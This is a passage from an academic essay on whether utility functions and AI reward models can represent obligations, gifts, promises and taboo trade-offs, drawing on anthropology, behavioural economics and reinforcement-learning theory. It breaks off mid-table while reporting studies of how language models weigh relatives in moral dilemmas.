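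Fiske's claim is about which calculations make sense to the people in a relationship, not which ones are possible. An accountant could estimate the market value of every meal the mother cooked, and her children could follow the figures and still think it absurd to send a bill. Some of the evidence for the four models comes from people calling someone by the wrong name, because they tend to confuse people they have the same kind of relationship with. This supports the four categories but is little evidence for Fiske's claim about which calculations make sense in each.

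### Tiv spheres of exchange

The anthropologist Paul Bohannan described limits on exchange that applied to the whole economy of the Tiv of Nigeria. In articles published in 1955 and 1959, he divided Tiv goods into three spheres. One contained food, chickens, goats, pots and tools. Another contained prestige goods such as cattle, slaves, brass rods and a white cloth called *tugudu*. The third consisted of rights in people, especially rights in women whom families could give in marriage. A man who wanted a wife was supposed to give a sister or another female relative in return.

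The Tiv considered trade within one sphere, such as yams for a pot, morally neutral. But when trade crossed spheres, they admired a man who turned food into brass rods or brass rods into a wife, and thought badly of one who did the reverse. In 1927 the British banned marriage by exchange and replaced it with payments. Money could eventually be used for everything, and Tiv elders complained that they were selling their daughters.

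The Tiv agreed on which sphere was highest, so they could rank the goods. The spheres therefore don't fit the description of incommensurable values very well, though they are often cited as a case. Prestige goods also didn't have absolute priority over food, since a man in serious need could exchange brass rods for food with less disgrace. The disapproval depended on the direction of the trade and the reason for it, and a single rate of exchange would leave out both.

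Later scholars questioned how separate the spheres had been. In *Marginal Gains* (2004), Jane Guyer argued that Bohannan had treated the Tiv as too self-contained. Their brass rods and cloth moved through regional trade, and people profited by converting one kind of good into another across its boundaries. The ban on exchange marriage also makes it hard to blame money alone for the change. Bohannan's account is better evidence of what Tiv thought people ought to do than of how often they did it. It also shows that people may refuse a trade for bad reasons, because the rules that kept women out of the market still let their male relatives exchange them.

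### Johnny and the million dollars

A taboo trade-off is an exchange that people think is wrong even to consider, such as money for a child. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) suggest that people find a trade-off taboo when it applies market pricing to something that one of Fiske's other three models should govern.

The first experiment included 127 students from political groups, 90 of whom were classified as conservatives, liberals, socialists or libertarians. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as a house, and nine that the law forbade or restricted, such as votes, body organs and the right to adopt orphans. On a scale from 1 to 7, average outrage was 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the others, though the twelve libertarians reported little outrage at either.

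The second experiment tested whether thinking about a trade can be wrong in itself. Its 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital director. In one version, he could pay a million dollars for a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or spend the money on equipment and salaries. In the other version, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and another sick boy. He decided either quickly or after much thought. The average outrage at Robert, again from 1 to 7, was:

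| What Robert chose | After a quick, easy decision | After a long, difficult one |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny, over the million dollars | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| The million dollars, over Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny, over another boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Another boy, over Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

The first row matters most. Johnny lives whether or not Robert thinks hard about the money, but people were much angrier with Robert if he did. When Robert had to choose between two children, people were angrier if he hadn't thought hard.

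Tetlock and colleagues interpret this as evidence that comparing a life with money damages the commitment to the life. A defender of ordinary trade-offs could reasonably reply that people find a choice difficult when they value the options almost equally, so Robert's hesitation implies that he valued the money almost as much as the child. Participants may have objected to how highly he valued the money, rather than to his comparing it with a life at all. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell participants that Robert took a long time only because the law required him to write a report on the costs. If people were still angry, the comparison itself would be the more likely cause.

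The scenarios were also imaginary, and participants gave up nothing by being outraged. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that what a community says about a sacred value may not match what its members choose.

### Money for land

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about possible peace deals for *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*. They used the term "moral absolutists" for participants who thought that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify the compromise they were asked about. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

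Each participant responded to one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. In the first version of a deal for settlers, for example, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank, and there would be two states. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. The third added no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

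Material benefits reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people who opposed the compromise but weren't absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased both among absolutists. A symbolic concession from the other side generally made absolutists less hostile. It roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust. If half of these students had reacted this way to the deal alone, about a third would have done so with the concession added.

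Neither incomplete preferences nor absolute priority explains why adding a billion dollars to a deal would make it worse, since under either one the money should have no effect or help slightly. The result fits the view that the money shouldn't count and that offering it is an insult. Still, many absolutists were open to compromise when the other side made a sacrifice of the same kind.

Another explanation is that participants took so large a sum as a sign that something was wrong with the deal or that the other side would break its promises. Symbolic concessions could similarly have worked by making peace seem more likely, but Ginges and colleagues found no sign that these concessions raised confidence in the deals. The deals were also hypothetical. Participants decided for themselves whether to call a value absolute, so those who did may have differed from the others in other ways.

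*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* gives a more hopeful picture of the same conflict. Representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians both preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo. The most popular deals offered practical benefits such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases, but the common ground also included recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. The two results are compatible because a deal can appeal to a population as a whole even if some of its members would fight to stop it. Bargaining over such things may still be possible despite the absolutists, but the 55 deals don't show that a larger payment will win over anyone who objects.

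### The day-care fine

If an offer of money can offend people, it can also release them from an obligation. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. The contract did not mention any penalty. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than three dollars, for a delay of ten minutes or more. They removed it twelve weeks later. Averaged over the centres, the number of late pickups per week was:

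| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not decide between them. In one, parents may have thought of the teacher's patience as a favour they shouldn't abuse. Once the centre charged for lateness, they saw that patience as a service and bought as much as they liked. They still saw it as a service after the fine ended, when it was free.

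The alternative explanation does not assume that parents felt any obligation. Selfish parents might have come on time because they feared that the centre would eventually exclude their child. When it introduced a small fine instead, they would have concluded that nothing worse was likely to happen, and they would still have believed this after the fine was removed. An ordinary utility function can represent such parents if their beliefs are allowed to change.

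Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup found some support for the first explanation in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (2019). They paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Fines payable to the partner made no difference on average, because more selfish people performed better under a fine while people who usually cared about others performed worse. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, so that nobody could think of it as compensating the partner, the second group became more likely to keep the agreement.

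Other evidence is less favourable to the idea that a price weakens an obligation. In an online survey based on the Haifa case, people said that a fine would make them late less often, and they returned to their usual answers once it was removed. Answers about an imaginary fine are weaker evidence than records of when parents actually arrive, but the Haifa study covered only ten centres in one part of one city. Teixeira (2024), in *Fines vs. Fees*, let people take money from someone else in an experiment. A fee they had to pay beforehand reduced how much they took, while an equal fine afterwards had no significant overall effect. A fee is more like a price than a fine is, so if a price always made people feel freer to take the money, the fee should have done so.

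### Why incentives and duties do not simply add up

Economists who design a fine or a reward often assume that it will leave people's moral motives unchanged. Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine “The Moral Sentiments”*, calls this the separability assumption. Under this assumption, moral motives can affect behavior, but the total effect is the sum of their effect and the incentive's.

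An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose parents' effort to be on time is the sum of a sense of duty, worth 10 points, and 0.4 points for every shekel of the fine. A 10-shekel fine should then raise their effort from 10 to 14. But suppose that the existence of any fine also reduces their sense of duty by 6 points. The total is now

10 − 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 8

so parents make less effort than before. The centre would need a fine above 15 shekels just to do better than it did with none.

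Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, also distinguish the effect of having an incentive from the effect of its size, which helps explain another experiment that Gneezy and Rustichini report. They gave students 60 shekels each to answer 50 questions from an IQ test, and offered some of them extra money for correct answers. Those promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than every other group, including those offered no extra money. Similarly, in *Material Benefits Crowd Out Moralistic Punishment*, a bonus for punishing unfair behaviour nearly halved people's willingness to punish, but a large enough payment restored that willingness.

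Bowles reviewed 41 experiments and found that separability, the assumption that incentives leave moral motives unchanged, commonly failed. Incentives usually weakened moral motives, an effect called crowding out, though in a few cases they strengthened them. According to Bowles, this happens because an incentive can lead people to think selfishness is appropriate in the situation, change what they want in the long term, make them feel controlled, or show them what the person offering it thinks of them.

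In one of the experiments, people in rural Colombia who depended on forests for their living played a game in which each could take more or less from a shared resource. At first they took about midway between what was best for the group and what was best for themselves. Groups that were then allowed to talk took less, although nobody could enforce a promise. Other groups faced a small fine for taking too much. They behaved well for two rounds, but by the last three their choices were almost entirely selfish.

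Crowding out makes it hard to learn people's values from how they respond to incentives. Suppose the woman's brother starts visiting their mother less often, and a system that manages the woman's money responds by offering him 5 dollars a visit. If he then visits even less, a model that assumes separability implies that he dislikes money or that his affection has faded for some other reason. But the offer itself may have changed the value that the system was meant to measure.

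### Where money does no harm

The idea of crowding out owes much to Richard Titmuss, who argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying for blood makes people less willing to donate it. In 2008, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson reported a Swedish experiment that partly supported him. Among women, an offer of about seven dollars cut the share willing to take the health examination for new donors from 52% to 30%, but letting them give the money to charity removed this effect. The offer had no significant effect among men.

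Larger studies of actual donations have mostly found that rewards increase giving. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and ran a field experiment. They reported in 2012 that rewards raised donations without raising the proportion of donors who had to be turned away, and that more valuable rewards had larger effects. A substantial part of the increase came from people who would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring drive, so the total gain was smaller than the increase at the drives that offered rewards. The rewards were also goods and gift cards, which donors may have taken as thanks rather than payment. Still, the results are strong evidence against the claim that rewarding a duty generally destroys it.

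Health services make trade-offs much like Robert's every week. For about twenty years, NICE, which advises England's health service on new treatments, usually accepted a cost of 20,000 to 30,000 pounds for each extra year of healthy life. With a million pounds, a hospital can buy ten such years through a treatment that costs 100,000 pounds per healthy year, or fifty through one that costs 20,000. If nobody is willing to compare the two, patients could lose forty years of healthy life.

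Described this way, the choice is between some patients and others, which people find tragic but not taboo. Describing it in terms of money hides who the other patients are. The woman might discover the same thing if she thought of the 2,000 dollars as a year of her nephew's school fees. People who refuse to put a price on a life may therefore still accept prices as a way of treating lives fairly, and a model based on a literal reading of their refusal would serve them badly.

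Money can also become part of an obligation. In *Money and the Morality of Exchange* (1989), the anthropologists Jonathan Parry and Maurice Bloch argued against the common view that money dissolves older ties wherever it arrives. They found that many societies distinguish a short-term sphere, where individuals may compete for profit, from a long-term sphere that maintains the household, the ancestors or the community. People may make money in the first as long as they contribute some of it to the second. Others condemn them if they use what belongs to the long-term sphere for their own gain.

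Janet Carsten's chapter in the book describes a Malay fishing village where men earned money by trading fish and gave it to their wives, who spent it on the household. Carsten compares this spending to cooking, because it turned the proceeds of trade into something the family could share. The woman abroad does much the same when she turns a cleaner's wage into her brother's groceries. Parry and Bloch's evidence consists of selected ethnographic cases, so it doesn't show how often money leaves obligations intact, but a few good cases are enough to refute the view that it never does.

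Bowles reports a related finding from experiments in 15 small-scale societies. People from the societies most involved in markets made more generous offers to strangers and rejected unfair offers more often. The villagers who trade most may have learned to deal fairly with people who are not their kin. People's behavior seems to depend less on whether money is present than on what they take it to mean.

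### What incomparability does to preference data

The raters' split over the carer showed that a choice doesn't reveal whether someone preferred one option or picked arbitrarily because she couldn't rank them. Wang adds a third possibility, that someone choosing Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday can start out unable to rank them and then form a preference by thinking it over. An AI system does little harm if it misreads a holiday choice, but misreading a choice about the frail mother matters more.

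Suppose raters compare three pieces of advice for the daughter. A is "take your mother in". A+ is the same advice with the name of a neighbour who can help on Tuesdays. B is "stay abroad and pay a carer". Say 99% of raters prefer A+ to A. Most find B incomparable with either, so they pick at random and split evenly between A and B, and between A+ and B.

The Bradley-Terry formula can't fit these answers. An even split between A and B means that they have equal scores, and the same goes for A+ and B, so A and A+ would also have to be equal. If each pair appears equally often, the best fit is a compromise:

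| Pair | What raters picked | What the reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 99% | 81% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 68% |
| B over A | 50% | 68% |

The model underestimates the one preference that almost everyone has and infers two that nobody has. Reinforcement learning can then exaggerate the inferred preferences, as it did with the 60–40 split. A developer with enough data of this kind could at least notice that the formula fits badly, but most datasets don't include a slightly improved version of each answer. Without one, the model treats "can't compare" as "equally good".

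Wang doubts that adding a "can't compare" answer would work on a large scale, because people would have to distinguish incomparability from indifference and uncertainty, and few have practised this. Relying on trained experts would make the data less representative. This seems too pessimistic, since raters don't need to know the theory to take the small-improvement test. A developer can add a small benefit to one option, such as the neighbour on Tuesdays, and see whether raters change their answers. The test can't rule out uncertainty, but it would catch many cases that the model now records as ties.

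Wang proposes giving an AI system several reward models with slightly different weights and letting it act only when they all agree. If they disagree, it would treat the choice as hard, much as the woman does between 1,500 and 4,000 dollars. Wang has not tested the idea, and someone would still have to decide which weights are reasonable. Stopping also isn't always practical, since a self-driving car can't hand every hard choice to its passenger, though an adviser on family matters has more time. Wang argues that if Sartre's student had found his choice easy, we would have thought something was wrong with him, and people may likewise distrust an AI system that finds such choices easy.

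Using several reward models would not help with a taboo, however. As long as each gives money some positive weight, they will all rate a deal as better if the payment is large enough, which is the mistake an adviser to Ginges's absolutists would make. Collecting the data can also go wrong. If a developer asks raters whether 2,000 or 5,000 dollars is a fair price for leaving a sick mother, those who think nobody should put a price on it have to pick one or skip the question. If they skip it, the reward model will learn mainly from people who share the views of Tetlock's twelve libertarians.

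## Whether a richer utility function can absorb these obligations

If a utility function favours a taboo deal because the payment is large, a defender of utility functions can argue that this one merely gives money the wrong weight. An economist can make that weight negative when somebody offers the money for leaving a sick mother, and can add terms for whatever else people care about, such as whether they kept a promise or who gave them a coat.

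The best defence of preference models is that a richer utility function can absorb these obligations. The axioms restrict the form of a ranking, but not what people may rank or why. Some functions failed only because they left something out. The one fitted to the Maasai trust game, for example, had no term for need. Modelling incomplete preferences takes a set of functions instead of one, which is also a modest change. It is less clear whether anyone could still test, learn and use a function with all these additions.

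### An altruistic family

Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, put other people's welfare into the utility function of one family member, the head. The head need not give orders, and is simply whoever cares enough about the others to share money with all of them. In the running example, that is the woman abroad. Suppose her brother's household earns 500 dollars a month, on top of the 400 she has left after rent and food. If *x* is what she keeps and *y* is what the household has to spend, one function that fits her is

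*u* = ln *x* + 8 ln *y*

She maximises it by keeping a ninth of the family's 900 dollars. She therefore keeps 100 and sends 300, which gives the household 800.

The function predicts more than her bank statements show. If the government takes 50 dollars from her and gives it to her brother, the family still has 900 dollars in total, so she cuts her transfer from 300 dollars to 250 and everyone can spend as much as before. She also partly insures his household against lost income. If its income falls by 90 dollars, she sends 310, leaving the household with 80 dollars less to spend and her with 10 less.

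Even a selfish brother has a reason to help her. Suppose he could give up 40 dollars in wages to sort out paperwork that saves her 100. The family's income would rise to 960, and his household's eight-ninths would rise by 53 dollars to 853. Becker called this result the "rotten kid" theorem. *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom 1989) showed that it holds only if family members can transfer welfare to one another much as they transfer money. It can fail if the brother gives up sleep instead of wages and the value he puts on sleep changes with his income.

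Becker's model implies that moving a dollar of income from a child to the parents would raise the parents' gift to the child by a full dollar. Joseph Altonji, Fumio Hayashi and Laurence Kotlikoff tested this by studying American parents who gave money to their grown children. They estimated in 1997 that the gift would rise by less than 13 cents.

An economist can bring the utility function closer to how people think about gifts by letting them value giving for its own sake. The woman would then care who paid for her nephew's school shoes, just as a Trobriand man cares whose yams fill his sister's storehouse. Becker considered such a function for charity and objected that it predicts less. If a donation is just another good the donor buys, the function doesn't imply that donors will give less as recipients get richer, yet American figures for 1929 to 1966 suggest that they do.

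### Envy, guilt and the ultimatum game

People also care about fair shares. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed a utility function for people who dislike unequal outcomes. If one player gets *x* and the other gets *y*, the first player's utility is

*U* = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

The envy weight α measures how much a player minds having less than the other player, and the guilt weight β measures how much she minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least zero, below 1 and no larger than α. If β were 1, a player who was ahead would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead, which they find implausible.

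In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing, which has a utility of zero. Suppose the sum is 10 dollars and the proposer offers *s*. If *s* is below 5, accepting gives the responder a utility of

*s* − α(10 − 2*s*)

This is negative when *s* is below 10α/(1 + 2α). With an envy weight of 1, she rejects any offer under 3.33 dollars, a third of the money.

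If *s* is above 5, accepting gives her *s* − β(2*s* − 10). When β is below 1, this is more than 10 − *s*, which is never negative. The model therefore implies that nobody rejects an offer above half. The table uses an envy weight of 1, and its last column shows what would happen if the guilt weight were outside the model's limits.

| Offer out of 10 dollars | Utility of accepting if β = 0.6 | Utility of accepting if β = 1.5 |
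|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 (rejects) | −4 (rejects) |
| 3 | −1 (rejects) | −1 (rejects) |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 4.4 | −1 (rejects) |
| 10 | 4 | −5 (rejects) |

The same formula can account for even splits between two people and very uneven ones in a market. In one market experiment, nine players competed to make an offer to a single responder, who could take only the best one. Within five or six rounds, competition had pushed the best offer up to practically the whole sum in all four countries where researchers ran the experiment. Fehr and Schmidt show that their formula predicts this whatever the players' weights. No bidder can prevent an unequal result, so each would rather win a little than lose to someone else.

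### Offers that were too generous

Almost all of this evidence had come from university students. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, took the ultimatum game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, where 564 pairs played it once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. Students offer 40% to 45% of the money on average, while average offers in these societies ranged from about a quarter, among the Quichua and Machiguenga of the Amazon, to 58%, among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

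In every society studied, people behaved as if they cared about more than their own money. Average offers were higher in societies more involved in markets, as in the experiments Bowles reports, and in societies where people gained more from cooperating outside the family. These two factors explained 47% of the differences between societies, while the players' age, sex and wealth explained little. Henrich and colleagues take this as evidence against the assumption that people are selfish, not against preference models, and suggest that people acquire preferences suited to the society they grow up in.

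In the strangest case, the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers above half about as often as offers below it. Eight of 30 Au responders and ten of 25 Gnau responders rejected their offers. Some proposers offered more than half, which Fehr and Schmidt's model also rules out, because it costs the proposer money and leaves him with less than the responder.

Henrich and colleagues suggest an explanation similar to Mauss's account of gifts. In these villages, accepting even an unsolicited gift creates a strong obligation to reciprocate. Someone who doesn't reciprocate has lower standing than the giver, who may ask for something in return at an awkward time or in an unwelcome form, such as political support. People who have learned to be wary of large gifts may refuse one even from a stranger who can never ask for anything in return. But nobody interviewed the Au and Gnau players after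 the game. Tracer (2004), in *Market integration, reciprocity and fairness in rural papua new guinea*, also mentions that the players were unfamiliar with impersonal transactions.

A defender of utility functions can easily fit the refusals in two ways. One is to raise the guilt weight to 1.5, as in the last column of the table. The other is to leave guilt out and subtract 3 points for every dollar above 5, to represent the burden of a debt. An offer of 8 then gives 8 − 3 × 3 = −1, the same as with the guilt weight. Each dollar above an even split increases the responder's lead by two dollars, so the two functions agree on every offer, even though the first describes a person who hates being ahead and the second a person who hates being indebted.

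Researchers could change the game to test whether someone refuses a generous split because they fear debt or because they hate being ahead. If a die chose the split, nobody would have given a gift, so someone who feared debt could accept 8 dollars, while someone who hated being ahead would still refuse. If the proposer chose the split and the experimenter then topped up the proposer's share to match, only someone who feared debt would have a reason to refuse.

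Later experiments made the single explanation less certain. Ensminger and Henrich report in *Introduction, Project History, and Guide to the Volume* that a second round with stricter procedures found the same pattern among the Au. Responders accepted even splits, but the more an offer exceeded half, the more often they refused it. The team added the Sursurunga, who live on another island of Papua New Guinea, to see whether people with similar gift-giving customs would do the same.

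In *Economic Experimental Game Results from the Sursurunga of New Ireland*, Bolyanatz found that offers in an economic game averaged 51% and that responders often rejected very large ones. Outside the game, a Sursurunga host who repays a gift of pork measures the new piece against a palm rib cut to the size of the old one, because giving too much would make the recipient uncomfortable. People can also use generosity against someone. When a woman fell out with her mother-in-law over a pair of flip-flops, her husband's family invited the whole village to a feast. She could either eat their pork and end the quarrel or stay away and look unforgiving.

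Yet when Bolyanatz asked players how they would feel about getting all the money, several spoke of shame or pity for the other person, and no one mentions debt in the answers he lists. Pity can't explain a refusal, since refusing leaves the other person with nothing as well. Some players had also misunderstood the game. Eight of the 29 responders refused even an equal split, and four of those, all closely related, would accept only the whole sum.

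The Samburu of Kenya behaved similarly, though perhaps for a different reason. In *Gifts or Entitlements*, Lesorogol found that 26% of responders said they would reject an offer of the whole stake, while none would reject offers of between 50% and 80%. Players said it wasn't right for the other person to give everything away. Lesorogol concludes that they saw the money as belonging to both players, and thinks this is a more likely reason than fear of debt.

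Lesorogol's results also show what a simple fairness function can miss. Samburu responders could refuse an offer of nothing at no cost, and anyone with an envy weight above zero should have done so, but only 32% did. In another game, a third player with 50 shillings could pay 10 of them to take 30 from someone who had divided 100 shillings unfairly. When the divider gave nothing, 93% of third players paid. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula for three players, paying is worthwhile only if 2α + β is more than 2. Since β can't exceed α, the envy weight α must be above two-thirds. The formula therefore implies that most people in one group felt no envy and nearly everyone in the other felt a great deal, although both groups came from the same community. Lesorogol's explanation is that Samburu rarely refuse a gift, however small, but are used to elders fining people who break the rules.

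### Sympathy and commitment

A defender of preference models can add terms for roles and duties to the utility function, but this changes what the function measures. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment as reasons for helping others. Someone acts from sympathy if she helps because another person's suffering makes her feel worse. She acts from commitment if she helps because she thinks it is right, even though she expects another option to leave her better off.

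Sen tells of a boy who lets his friend choose between a large apple and a small one. The friend takes the large one, and the boy is annoyed. When the friend asks which one the boy would have taken, he says the small one. The friend then asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. This would be a good answer if the boy had wanted his friend to enjoy the large apple. But he would have taken the small one only out of politeness, so his friend's choice left him worse off.

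Becker's head of the family acts from sympathy, but an economist can also represent commitment by adding a term to the utility function that rises when the woman does her duty. The function will then rank her options correctly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends this broad use of "preference" to mean a ranking that already takes account of everything a person considers relevant, including her duties. This answers Sen's objection insofar as the function can represent her ranking, but higher utility no longer means that she is better off.

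The difference matters when a system acts for her. Suppose the system detects that she always pays when a relative asks for help, and starts passing on requests that her spam filter used to catch. She may be glad to hear of them if she gives from sympathy. But if she gives from commitment, each request costs her money she would rather have kept, and she may wish she had never seen it.

### The last apple

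In another apple example, from Sen's later work, a dinner guest would like an apple but takes nothing because only one is left in the bowl. He would have taken one if there had been two. He seems to rank taking nothing above taking an apple when there is one apple, and the reverse when there are two, so no single ranking of those two options fits both choices.

The usual repair is to treat "taking the last apple" as a separate option. This is as reasonable as distinguishing tobacco that Tsab keeps in secret from tobacco he openly refuses a neighbour. But labelling every option with the full menu it came from goes too far. Ten options can form 1,023 menus, which gives 5,120 labelled options, each on only one menu. No two choices can then conflict, so even a guest who picked at random would count as consistent.

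A defender should therefore add only the labels that a known rule requires. Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner did this in 1996 for the rule of never taking the single largest piece. They worked out the pattern of choices the rule would produce, so an observer can check whether someone follows it. The observer still has to know which rule to look for, and can't learn that from a list of the guest's choices.

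### Promises as outcomes

Some philosophers, including James Dreier and Douglas Portmore, have defended versions of the idea that a similar method can handle duties in general. They consequentialise a duty, which means they describe keeping it as part of a good outcome, so that a person who seeks the best outcome does what the duty requires.

Suppose the woman has promised to pay her nephew's school fees on the first of the month. The simplest function subtracts 10 points for every broken promise. If she could break her promise and use the money to stop two cousins from breaking theirs, the function would give breaking it the higher score, because losing 10 points is better than losing 20. But most people would say she should keep her own promise.

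The economist can change the function so that it counts only promises that she breaks, but the problem returns if breaking this promise would let her keep two others next year. The penalty then has to apply only to a promise that she is breaking now. This version gives the right answer, but each of her cousins needs a different function, and she will need another one next year.

Campbell Brown argued in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that, on a precise definition of consequentialism, this method can't recast several kinds of moral theory as consequentialist. Critics add that the method gets the explanation backwards. The woman would say that breaking her promise is bad because she owes her nephew the fees, not that she owes him the fees because a world with a broken promise is worse. An economist who only wants to predict her choices can ignore this objection, but an adviser can't, because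 a system that simply minimised her broken promises could do so by talking her out of making any.

### Rewards that depend on the past

Gifts and promises create duties that depend on what happened earlier. In reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends only on the current situation and action, a condition called the Markov property. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel, Will Dabney and colleagues proved that there are tasks that no reward of this kind can express.

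Suppose, for example, that the woman and her brother agree that she will nurse their mother in either winter or summer each year and work in the other season. Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for nursing and working in winter, and *c* and *d* the rewards for nursing and working in summer.

| What she does | Total reward | Does it keep the agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses in winter, works in summer | *a* + *d* | Yes |
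| Works in winter, nurses in summer | *b* + *c* | Yes |
| Nurses in both seasons | *a* + *c* | No |
| Works in both seasons | *b* + *d* | No |

The totals for the two acceptable years add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable years. Therefore, no values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* can make both acceptable years score higher than both unacceptable ones.

The fix is to make the summer reward depend on what she did in winter, and one point for doing the opposite is enough. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling, John Martin and colleagues worked out when a ranking of whole histories can be turned into a sum of rewards for single steps. Their result requires von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and one more, which implies, roughly, that the ranking of two possible futures doesn't depend on what came before them. Promises violate this condition,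 because whether the woman should send 300 dollars next month or save it may depend on what she told her brother last week.

A designer can satisfy the condition by including a record of the past in the description of the present. But even if the record notes only whether she sent money each month, there are 2⁷² possible records after six years, more than four billion trillion, and her life is an example of only one. No system could learn a separate value for each. The designer has to decide which facts to keep, such as whether a promise is outstanding, which requires knowing what creates an obligation and what discharges it.

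### Too flexible to learn or too simple to fit

These repairs make the function more accurate by making it more flexible. With enough terms for roles, menus and past events, it could fit the woman's transfers perfectly, but it could have fitted a daughter who sent nothing just as well. It would predict nothing new until someone held the terms fixed.

More data about behaviour would not fix them. Ng and Russell found that many rewards fit the same behaviour even if the observer knows the person chooses optimally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped the assumption of optimal choice because people make mistakes. An observer then has to infer both what a person wants and how she turns her wants into actions, and many combinations produce exactly the same behaviour. The woman may want to support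 her brother and be good at doing so. She may want to ruin him and be so bad at it that she always does the opposite. Or she may want nothing and send the money out of habit.

Scientists usually make such a choice by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this doesn't help here, because some of the absurd combinations are about as simple as any that fit. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite takes little more than two minus signs, one on what she wants and one on how she chooses. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about values or rationality that behaviour alone can't provide.

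A simple function avoids much of this trouble. Fehr and Schmidt's has two weights, which an economist can estimate from a few choices, and evidence can show it to be wrong, as it did in New Guinea. It had no way to represent the difference between refusing a gift and imposing a fine. So economists can't identify a function from behaviour if it is flexible enough to include every obligation, and the simpler functions they can learn leave some out.

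### What ethnography and language can add

A defender of richer utility functions can reply that economists don't have to learn values from behaviour alone. An ethnographer can report that large gifts create debts in one place, that the last apple is off limits in another, and that a Maasai partner should give only what is needed. Each report suggests a particular term for the utility function and rules out many others. The economist can then estimate a few weights from choices, and the resulting function is neither empty nor limited to money.

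The New Guinea experiments are the best evidence that a richer utility function can absorb these obligations. After the Au and Gnau results, the researchers chose the Sursurunga because of what ethnographers knew about gifts in that region, and they found the same unusual refusals. A utility function with a term for oversized gifts would have predicted these refusals, while one fitted to students' behaviour would not. But ethnography predicted the behaviour better than it identified the motive. The Sursurunga players talked about shame, and the Samburu refused the whole stake without any obvious fear of debt.

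People's stated reasons can narrow down the motives further. If the woman says that she is taking her turn because her brother supported her for six years, an observer can expect her to stop when her turn is over, and can rule out other explanations that are consistent with her 72 bank statements. Language models have learned from a lot of text in which people give reasons like this, so they could suggest terms for the utility function that an economist would not have thought of.

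To use such statements, an observer must assume that the reasons people give are usually honest and roughly right. Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs assumptions of this kind. This one is sensible, but it can fail. Bolyanatz warns that players may have constructed their explanations after the game. The woman might tell her brother that it is her turn, tell a friend that she is afraid of gossip, and believe both.

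Of the three senses of "capture", representation remains almost fully possible. Inference is possible only with information from outside the record of choices. Much of what the finished function contains about obligation therefore comes from the ethnographer or the woman herself, and the choices mainly determine the weights.

The function is least reliable as a guide to action. Suppose an economist correctly works out that the woman loses 10 points of utility whenever she fails to send the money. A system could prevent that loss by making sure she always pays, or by persuading her that she owes her brother nothing. If the 10 points measure a bad feeling, both methods work, and the second saves her $300 a month. If they measure a duty she really has, the second method only stops her from noticing that she has failed to meet it.

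## How current AI models weigh relationships

People ask language models whether to move home, lend a brother money or end a friendship. Since early 2025, researchers have tested how these models weigh relatives and dependants against other considerations, usually by giving a model a dilemma with two options and counting how often it picks each. The newest OpenAI models in these tests are GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Both are older than GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so the assistants people use in late 2026 may answer differently.

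### When a relative replaces a stranger

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 language models dilemmas in which they had to choose between keeping a moral rule and breaking it. A dilemma of this kind might be whether to kill a gang's leader if that is the only way to save its hostages. Some people who would refuse might change their minds if the hostages were their own family. The researchers then changed one detail, such as making the person at risk a relative or friend, and measured how much more often a model broke the rule. Other versions described the suffering vividly or spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do. 20 of the dilemmas were also given to 132 people in a survey.

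The table gives the average rise, in percentage points, in how often each group broke the rule:

| Who answered | Relative or friend at risk | Vivid suffering | Consequences spelled out |
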